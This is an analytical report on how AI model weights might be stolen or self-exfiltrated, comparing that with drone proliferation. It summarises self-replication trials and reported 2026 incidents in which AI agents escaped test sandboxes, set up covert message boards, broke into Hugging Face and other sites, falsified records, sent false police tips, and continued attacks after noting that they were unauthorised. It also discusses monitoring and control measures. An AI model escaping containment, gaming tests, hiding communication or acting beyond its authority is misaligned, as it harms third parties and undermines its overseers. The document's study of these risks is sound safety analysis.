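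In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced more than 100 security controls with its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on outgoing data. The company intended these controls to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not targeted attacks by states or the most sophisticated insiders. This is close to the aim of SL3. However, Anthropic assessed its own security, and the announcement is more than a year old.

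The 2026 breaches at Fireworks show that hosting companies can be breached, but they don't show how well Anthropic or OpenAI protects its own weights. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face and reached internal datasets and credentials, though Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. The security of hosting companies and suppliers also matters to the leading developers, because RAND's SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer.

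### What a thief still needs

Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights and says a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the files.

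The thief also needs suitable hardware. A model that takes up one terabyte of memory would fit on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Companies rent out servers with eight of these chips, so a criminal could run one copy fairly easily. Serving millions of customers or running thousands of agents at once would take a data centre. A shortage of chips therefore limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model more than whether they can use it at all.

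Weights also lose their commercial value as better models appear. In September 2026, an American developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview for its hacking ability would have had an advantage over users of open models for only those few months.

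The stolen model would still be dangerous until defenders repaired the flaws it exploits. Removing its safeguards might also be cheap. The House committees' report puts the cost for Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

### Thefts that nobody notices

The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu are known because the leakers posted the files publicly. A foreign intelligence service would keep its copy secret, so the short list of known thefts may be missing the most serious ones.

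RAND offers some support for this suspicion. Most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If, for illustration, the public learned of one theft in ten, there would be a 59% chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) that none of five thefts had become public.

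On the other hand, it's hard to copy terabytes of data without leaving traces, and RAND considers the size of the files an advantage for defenders. Secret thefts are plausible, but the lack of public evidence doesn't show that they have happened. The public record also doesn't provide a reliable value for p, the yearly chance of a serious leak at a given developer.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, tried to fill this gap in letters dated 30 September 2026. He asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their models' weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out America's lead. Alper reports that the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Even full answers would cover only the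 attempts the companies had detected.

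## AI agents outside their test environments, in trials and in the incidents of 2026

Even without a human thief, an agent could copy its own model's weights from the developer's computers to an outside one. The publicly known cases of this come from experiments. In 2026, agents broke into real organisations' computers several times, but apparently did not copy their own weights there.

### What a model would need to survive on its own

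An agent that left its developer's computers would need others to run on. It could rent them, which takes a steady supply of money, or break into someone else's. It would then have to copy over its weights and the software that runs the model and connects it to tools, start the copy, and keep it running while the computers' owner, the developer or the police tried to shut it down.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these abilities separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, but AISI added that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that in late 2025 the five best models were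 good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the computers. The tests took place in simplified environments, and AISI says that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in reality.

A model is also more likely to complete any one stage than all of them. If it completed each of four stages 60% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four 13% of the time.

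*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds on only 7% of tries has about a 52% chance of doing so (1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>). An escaping agent might not get ten tries, because a failed try could alert the people guarding it.

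### Trials of the whole sequence

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the stages together. They told an agent on one computer to break into a second, copy a model there and start it. A run succeeded if the copy answered questions. Customers have no access to the weights of Claude and GPT, so agents using those models copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, while the Qwen agents copied themselves.

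| Model running the agent | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Refusals made a large difference for some models, such as GPT-5.4, which refused more than half of the time. Refusals offer less protection with Qwen because users can retrain it.

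In a separate demonstration, run only once, the researchers gave one instruction to an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B in Canada. It broke into a computer in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a computer in Finland, and the next copy reached a computer in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, the second and third steps of a chain succeeded only 9% and 6% of the time.

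The number of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one new copy on average before someone shuts it down. To do that, each copy needs at least 17 attempts at a 6% success rate, or at least four at 33%.

Those attempts would have to be against targets as easy as the ones in the trials. Each target had one simple flaw and no other defences, and in the demonstration each also had a powerful AI chip that the copy could use. The agents started on a computer where they had free access to the weights, so the trials did not test whether they could take protected weights, which RAND's security levels are meant to prevent. Some agents, mostly those running on Claude Opus 4.6, didn't copy Qwen from that computer but downloaded it from Hugging Face, which required no break-out because its developer had already published it.

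All these agents copied models because someone told them to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found no evidence by late 2025 that models try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments that come closer to spontaneous replication. In one, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that the developer would replace them. In both, the researchers had set up a situation where copying was useful.

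Developers have nonetheless given self-replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but dropped that trigger in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

### What a test without safeguards can show

Testers often switch off a model's filters and reduce its refusals, because they learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses to try. The results indicate what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or removing its safeguards. They are much less useful for estimating how often the version sold to customers would do the same thing.

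OpenAI has measured this difference for one kind of misbehaviour, counting how often agents attacked the computers around them while working on a set of hacking problems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT service. However, customers use agents far more than testers do. OpenAI gives only the ratio, but if the rate fell from, say, 1% to 0.01%, a million difficult tasks would still produce a hundred attacks.

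Testing AI agents can also cause harm. On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its security tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (2026) reports that one agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems.

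### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident OpenAI has disclosed began with a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks with reduced safeguards. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

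The main events, mostly from OpenAI's account, were:

- **12 May:** During an earlier training run, an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service.
- **26 May:** An agent got onto the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed activity of this kind in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not understand its significance.
- **4 to 8 July:** Heavy use by agents crashed the shared service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed.
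- **8 July:** Agents in the ExploitGym test set up a new message board.
- **10 July:** An agent found Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed online, and shared them.
- **11 July:** Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cut off their access.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had attacked it, without knowing whose it was.
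- **19 July:** An alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents' activity in the company's own systems.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion about two days after it reached the production systems. OpenAI's alert came eight days after that point, and 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Some staff had seen part of the problem beforehand. This was also the case at Pirbright, where people knew about the damaged pipe.

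*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the attack had affected it. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents had also gained full control of a group of research computers at OpenAI.

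Three outside researchers examined the agents' messages and records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

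The agents did limited damage at Hugging Face, considering how far they got. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be related to hacking tests, according to a statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset, where other people could have downloaded it.

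### Why the agents attacked

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. The 898 tasks included 198 that OpenAI had never seen a model solve, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them may have had no solution, because ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the required method.

OpenAI says a main cause was agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face for a somewhat different reason, mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the required method. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

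Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One paused for this reason, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious, according to Fortune (2026).

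The evidence for the number of agents is stronger than the evidence for their motives. The investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had sent them, which confirmed that the records they had covered nearly all of the activity on the board. The records were too long for people to read in six days, so to understand what the agents were doing, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, although the ones the investigators found were small experiments. OpenAI did not pay for the report but could remove confidential information from it.

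The investigators were not asked to find out how training had produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to study this after such incidents, and says the work could take weeks or months. In its own analysis, OpenAI found that complex cheating and forbidden communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It thinks training rewarded some of the cheating, and that agents learned to communicate from other exercises in which they were supposed to cooperate.

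### Other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own tests. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the review found Claude models had broken into outside organisations as early as April. An error had connected some tests to the internet, and the models mistook real computers for part of the exercise. The models stole login details and a database from one organisation, and used malicious software to steal login details from another.

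The review found three affected organisations, about one for every 47,000 tests. That rate is low, but a developer that runs this many tests can still expect several incidents.

The review also missed a case. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable during a hacking exercise. It then looked for other ways to reach the target and got into real systems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the AI agent Anthropic used to search its records overlooked the transcripts of this exercise, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR.

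More cases involving OpenAI's agents came out in September. The agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board, impersonating the moderators. They had also left messages on at least ten other websites, including a teacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. Most of this was closer to spam than to hacking. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that another OpenAI agent hacked a national healthcare database in Australia while doing research, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of unconfirmed breaches involving their agents.

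Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* that Anthropic disclosed three incidents of another kind on 9 October. Its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. An agent with access to a web form can send the police a false tip without being good at hacking.

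Google's Gemini 4 Argon was reportedly involved in an incident later that month, although Google did not run the agents. The research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to problems supposedly from a mathematics test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI, and never to give up. The problems did not exist. On 20 October, the agents began looking for administrators' passwords and private records on Epoch's live website. In three hours, they sent 36,411 requests to a test page that Epoch had prepared and 487 messages to its staff, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Epoch could not confirm which model the agents ran on.

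These cases are too varied, and the reporting too patchy, to calculate an incident rate. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, listed 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the reports fully explained the cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026).

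### Whether any weights left

No one has confirmed that, in any of these incidents, an agent copied its developer's secret weights to an outside computer. The agents in Anthropic's incidents and those at Hugging Face, the Australian database, the wikis and Epoch acted on outside systems while their models ran elsewhere.

In late October, AI agents also reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). A breach of business systems is not evidence that anyone reached the model weights, which a developer can store separately.

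OpenAI isolated the research model's weights after the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could also stop them once it noticed what they were doing.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Suppose that five developers have each run capable agents for two years without losing any weights this way. By the 3/N rule from the dispute over laboratory accidents, the true rate could still be as high as 30% per developer per year, even assuming that somebody would have noticed any loss.

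### Loss of control, bad settings or weak security

One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack on Hugging Face a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also called it a warning shot and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Good evidence supports this view, since the agents organised an attack that no person had ordered, and many continued after writing that it was unauthorised. But their aim was to pass a test, and OpenAI regained control.

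ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* argues that the agents were just following their instructions, and that companies should check their settings more carefully. This fits Anthropic's first three cases, in which a mistake had connected the tests to the internet and the models mistook real targets for test ones. It is a poor explanation of OpenAI's case, because those agents were told to use only one particular flaw and found previously unknown flaws to get out. A test environment with no connection to other computers might still have held them, so the sandbox's design mattered even though no single setting was wrong.

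A third view is that these were ordinary security failures. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg many people in his field would find Anthropic's mistake "sloppy", and that a normal security company could face lawsuits for something similar. Schneier, an American security expert, compares the attack on Hugging Face to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police, but its chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

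The victims' side also had ordinary security weaknesses that a human attacker could have used. The agents used login details that people had left online and a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to everyone.

These views are compatible. Training and impossible tasks help explain why OpenAI's agents tried to break out, while weak isolation and poor monitoring help explain why they succeeded. OpenAI already had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement after it knew what to look for.

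### Schedules, contractors and pauses

These incidents provide little evidence about whether competition makes developers careless. OpenAI did not blame a release date or a rival in its account, and the outside investigators did not examine how the company managed its safeguards. The research model was not about to go on sale. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI at first described the model as "pre-release" but later said that it was not Astra, the product it was preparing to launch.

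Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company resumed testing within days of the July outage, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. Some of these decisions could reflect haste, but they could also result from poor communication between teams, which is OpenAI's explanation.

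Outside contractors were involved in some cases. Anthropic's January incident happened in another company's test environment. ITPro reports that Anthropic was working with a partner when a "miscommunication" gave its models internet access in the first three cases. OpenAI has mentioned a separate incident involving Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. When several developers use the same contractor, their risks are less independent.

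After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It also moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI said the work had caused significant costs and delays. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

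In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, the leading firm pauses out of self-interest when the danger to its own future is high. OpenAI's decision to pause training loosely fits that prediction, since its agents had taken over part of its own research systems as well as attacking another company. But the firms in the model slow down to prevent a disaster, and OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

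## How drones and armed robots have spread through recent wars

The spread of drones is easier to follow than the theft of AI model weights, because a drone that hits its target leaves wreckage that the victims can take apart, while a thief can keep a stolen model secret. Much of the spread was deliberate, with owners selling their drones or giving them to allies.

### How investigators trace a weapon

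Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, sends teams to war zones to examine weapons that soldiers or police have recovered. The teams photograph each item and record the date and place. According to the organisation's *Field Work*, the teams do not base investigations on pictures from social media, because it is hard to verify where those pictures came from.

Investigators can often identify a weapon by comparing it with others. In 2022, Conflict Armament Research matched drones recovered in Ukraine to Iranian ones by their cabling, labels, airframes, motors, gyroscopes and part numbers, FlightGlobal reports. Date stamps on components also help show when a weapon was built. The organisation's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023) describes an Iranian-made drone that Ukrainian forces recovered in April 2023. One of its voltage converters dated from the second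 week of January, so the drone was built, shipped and launched within 15 weeks.

Serial numbers give a rough idea of production. In October 2023, a fragment marked "Ы421" suggested that Russia had made at least 400 drones of one type, according to Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023). Allied statisticians faced the same problem with German tanks in the Second World War. If investigators have k serial numbers and the highest is m, the standard estimate of the total is

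m + m/k − 1.

A single fragment numbered 421 gives an estimate of 841 units produced, with a very wide margin of error. Ten fragments with the same highest number would give 462. The formula assumes the numbers start at 1 and have no gaps, so a factory can make the estimate wrong by skipping some.

To find out how a weapon reached its user, investigators ask the manufacturer who bought it, then ask that buyer, and so on. Conflict Armament Research sent 3,087 such requests between 2015 and 2019 and received replies to 40% of them, according to its *A Case For Tracing*. In 30% of attempted traces, the records no longer existed or nobody could obtain them. In 2017, the organisation traced Islamic State's shop-bought drones to several countries in Europe and the Middle East, but the manufacturer did not share precise sales records.

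The electronics in drones usually pass through several distributors, so a component can be traced to its maker but rarely to whoever sold it to an army. The maker may have broken no law.

Evidence of who supplied a weapon is much stronger when the suspected supplier has admitted using the same weapon elsewhere. Iran denied supplying drones to Russia, but it claimed an attack on Kurdish groups in northern Iraq on 28 September 2022. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iranian UAVs in Ukraine* (2023) compares drone wreckage from that attack with drone wreckage from Ukraine. The engines and the honeycomb material inside the wing stabilisers were nearly identical.

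### The Shahed-136 in Russia

The Iranian Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven drone about 3.5 metres long that flies to a target and explodes. It reportedly has a range of more than 2,000 kilometres and carries up to 90 kilograms of explosive. Russia was running short of guided missiles when its officials went to Iran to inspect these drones in July 2022. *From Shahed to Geran* (Bondar, 2026) dates the first shipment to mid-August. On 13 September, Ukrainian forces found the first wreck near Kupiansk, already marked with the Russian name, Geran-2.

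Iran also sold Russia the means to make its own drones. Under the contract, a Russian company at Alabuga in Tatarstan received about 600 disassembled drones, training, production equipment and parts for almost 1,350 more, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024). The company itself was then to supply the engines, electronics and warheads for another 4,000.

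Satellite pictures suggest that regular production at the Yelabuga drone factory had begun by September 2023, about 13 months after the first delivery. The site has grown from two unfinished buildings in late 2021 to as many as 116, with housing for about 20,000 workers, according to *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Estimates of Russia's drone output differ. CSIS cites reports of more than 5,500 drones a month but cautions that satellite pictures can't confirm production rates. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked plans for a carbon fibre plant that could add 28,000 drone bodies a year, an increase of 78%, which implies current production of about 36,000 a year, or 3,000 a month. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia makes 3,000 a month of the newer jet-powered models alone,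 but El Español's *Rusia fabrica 3.000 drones Geran-4 y Geran-5 al mes* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified this figure.

Russian engineers soon modified the Iranian design, adding a more powerful warhead with tungsten pellets and the Kometa, an antenna that resists jamming of satellite navigation, according to Long War Journal's *More Evidence That Russia’s Making Iranian Drones*. Later drones had mobile phone modems, which sent flight data to chatbots in popular messaging apps. Russian forces could use this data to work out where Ukraine was shooting drones down, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Equips Shahed-136 Drones With Mobile Communication Modules*.

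Russia also replaced the Iranian engine with a Chinese one. Frontelligence notes in *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* that the Chinese engine is almost identical to a German model, the Limbach L550. A drone design can therefore spread part by part, and the maker of an engine may not know which drones will use a copy of it.

Bondar finds that Russian factories now change the drone within weeks of learning what works in combat, and considers Russia better at this than Iran. If Iran regretted the sale, it could withhold parts and advisers, but Russia no longer depends on either. This is one of the clearest cases of a weapon passing permanently out of its developer's control, though it happened because Iran chose to sell, not because of a failure at an Iranian laboratory.

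### Its relatives in Yemen, China and the United States

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, call their version of the Shahed-136 the Waid-2. Defense News (2024) reports that American intelligence analysts matched its wing stabilisers to drones shown in Iran and to debris from Ukraine. It is unclear when the Houthis first used it. Bondar says they used drones of this class against Saudi Arabia in 2019, while DIA wrote in August 2023 that they had displayed the Shahed-136 but not yet attacked anyone with it. Bondar and DIA may be describing different drones in the same family. By early 2024, the Houthis were using the Shahed-136 against ships in the Red Sea, according to CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*.

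Unlike Russia, the Houthis still seem to need regular deliveries. In July 2025, CENTCOM's *Yemeni Partners Successfully Interdict Massive Iranian Weapons Shipment Bound for the Houthis* (2025) announced that the Houthis' Yemeni opponents had seized more than 750 tons of weapons and equipment, including hundreds of drone engines. Conflict Armament Research examined more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in 2024 and 2025. The National (2026) reports that only 5% came from Iran and the rest from 16 other countries and territories. Labels showed which weapon each part belonged to, and one investigator called the shipments "DIY kits".

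The Houthis are trying to become less dependent. They have bought drone parts from China, and one shipment intercepted in 2025 included manufacturing equipment, according to Long War Journal's *Yemeni officials seize weapons sent to Houthis* (2025). Still, the difference between the Houthis and Russia suggests that a recipient's industry determines whether a sale gives it weapons or the ability to make them.

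China showed the Feilong-300D, its own version of Iran's Shahed drone, at an air show in 2024. The American copy, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), costs about $35,000. The Arizona company SpektreWorks developed LUCAS after US forces obtained a Shahed and engineers studied it. The United States first used LUCAS in combat in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran.

### The RQ-170, a copy made from a capture

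Iran had earlier copied the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy, jet-powered American spy drone. One came down in eastern Iran in December 2011 during a mission from Afghanistan. Iranian officials claimed that their specialists had taken control of it, while American officials blamed a malfunction. President Obama asked for the drone back, and Iran refused.

In 2014, Iran displayed what it called a working copy of the captured RQ-170, and later a smaller armed version named Saegheh. In February 2018, an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed from Syria, and Israeli officers said that its design came from the RQ-170. The Iranian aircraft's shape supports this, but does not show whether Iran also copied the sensors, the software or the materials that hide the original from radar.

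Roughly six years passed between Iran's capture of the RQ-170 and that flight, whereas Russia took 13 months to start regular production of the Shahed. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the RQ-170 is a far more complicated machine. But a willing seller can also transfer much more know-how than a wreck. Russia had Iranian instructors, tools and parts, while Iran had to work out the American design from a single damaged aircraft.

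### Cheap drones in Latin America

First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft whose pilot wears goggles showing live video from the drone's camera. They cost a few hundred dollars, and both armies in Ukraine crash them into vehicles and soldiers in huge numbers. Armed groups can buy the parts online, but pilots who know how to build, arm and fly the drones are harder to find.

ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence around the world, counted about 670 events involving armed drones in Latin America from 2018 to August 2026. More than 72% of them took place after the start of 2025. About a third of the 670 events killed someone. The number of groups using armed drones rose from five in 2024 to 19 in 2026, according to Infobae's *Ecuador emerge como nueva frontera del uso criminal de drones armados* (2026).

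These figures include both camera drones that drop grenades and FPV drones that crash into a target. Most are simple commercial models, with prices starting at about $600. A person usually flies either kind by remote control.

Colombia has the most drone attacks in Latin America, but the counts vary. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives ACLED's figures for 2023 to 2025 and the defence ministry's. For 2026, *Colombia es el país con más ataques con drones en América Latina* (Díaz, 2026) cites an intelligence report, and Veja's *Como guerrilhas colombianas incorporam táticas da guerra na Ucrânia* (2026) cites the Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian research institute that uses data from the security forces.

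| Count of drone attacks in Colombia | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 | Over 200 by early September |
| Defence ministry | 0 | 61 | 333 | Not given |
| Intelligence report cited by Díaz | Not given | Not given | 333 | 418 by October |
| Fundación Ideas para la Paz | Not given | Not given | Not given | Over 300 by November |

Some published claims are unreliable. Díaz reports a 125% increase in 2026, but a rise from 333 to 418 is 26%. Diálogo Américas' *Drones* repeats a figure of more than 8,000 attacks in 2025, 24 times the ministry's total, perhaps because someone counted individual drones or explosives. Gustavo Petro, Colombia's president at the time, said a drone had brought down a police helicopter and killed at least 13 people. The Brazilian Report's *Is drone warfare becoming the new normal in Latin America?* says investigators found that a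 buried bomb had destroyed it.

Still, ACLED and the ministry both recorded a rise from almost no attacks in 2023 to well over a hundred in 2025. Better reporting could explain some of this increase, but probably not all of it.

Counts of cartel drone attacks in Mexico disagree even more. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The last three figures total 600 in two and a half years, but NCITE, an American research centre on terrorism, counted only 221 incidents in the five years from 2021 to 2025. The two must have used different sources or definitions, so neither figure can be safely compared with Colombia's.

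### Did fighters bring the skill home from Ukraine?

Thousands of Colombians have fought for Ukraine, and according to Veja they are the largest foreign contingent in its forces. Guerrillas in Colombia now use tactics seen in that war. In one recent attack, drones dropped more than 20 explosives on a police base in El Tambo within an hour. Some groups also control drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the aircraft, so there is no radio signal to jam.

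This evidence doesn't prove that returning fighters taught the guerrillas, who could instead have learned from online videos and building guides, or by experimenting. ICTJ's *Colombia’s Armed Groups Recruit Children and Train Them in Drone Warfare* (2026) reports findings by Human Rights Watch that armed groups use children to pilot drones loaded with explosives, so at least some of the training takes place in Colombia.

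Officials suspect a more deliberate transfer of drone skills. Kempkey and colleagues describe reports from July 2025 that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. The investigation alone doesn't show that they had, and Kempkey and colleagues note that attacks in Mexico had begun to rise earlier. The increase in 2021 came before Russia's full-scale invasion. War on the Rocks mentions a separate allegation that Russia trained Colombian groups.

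There is better evidence that Colombian fighters took military skills to Sudan, though they may not have learned them in Ukraine. Since 2024, hundreds of former Colombian soldiers have fought there for the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army. In December 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned people and companies it accused of recruiting them, and said the Colombians had served as drone pilots and instructors, among other roles. Some of the men had already described their recruitment to Colombian journalists.

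### Drones in African wars

African governments bought most of their larger armed drones. Ethiopia acquired Turkish, Chinese and Iranian models during its war with Tigrayan forces, which began in 2020. Sudan's army has flown the Iranian Mohajer-6, a type that Ukraine recovered nearly intact from the Black Sea in October 2022. The Rapid Support Forces have also obtained long-range drones, and in May 2025 the army blamed the group for several days of drone attacks on Port Sudan. Sudan's government accuses the United Arab Emirates of supplying it, which the Emirates deny.

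Smaller armed groups have also adopted cheap drones. In December 2024, Islamic State's West African branch attacked a Nigerian army base with drones carrying grenades. Tuareg rebels in northern Mali use FPV drones, and Mali's government accuses Ukraine of helping them. After the rebels and jihadist fighters defeated Malian troops and Russian mercenaries in July 2024, a Ukrainian intelligence spokesman hinted that the rebels had received useful information. Mali broke off diplomatic relations with Ukraine, which denied involvement. Even if Ukraine did provide information, that would not show that it taught the rebels to fly drones.

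### How far autonomy has spread

Most of the weapons in these counts do not choose their own targets, so the counts do not measure how far autonomous weapons have spread. A person flies the FPV and grenade-dropping drones. The original Shahed-136 needs no pilot, but it flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch. OSMP's *Shahed-131 &amp; -136 UAVs*, a visual guide from a munitions archive, describes such drones as essentially guided missiles.

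Basic flight control is the form of autonomy that has spread most widely. ArduPilot, which hobbyists began developing in the late 2000s, is free software that keeps a drone stable and steers it along a planned route. Ukraine used it in June 2025 to attack bomber bases deep inside Russia with drones hidden in trucks. Its developers could not have prevented this, because anyone can copy the published code. ArduPilot does not decide what to attack, though, and farmers and surveyors use it too.

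Jammers often cut the video link during the last few hundred metres of an FPV drone's flight, so some drones carry a target-tracking module, a small onboard computer that takes over the steering. The pilot marks a vehicle in the picture, and the software follows it until impact. In July 2025, Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 such kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract. A person still selects the target but cannot call off the attack once the link fails.

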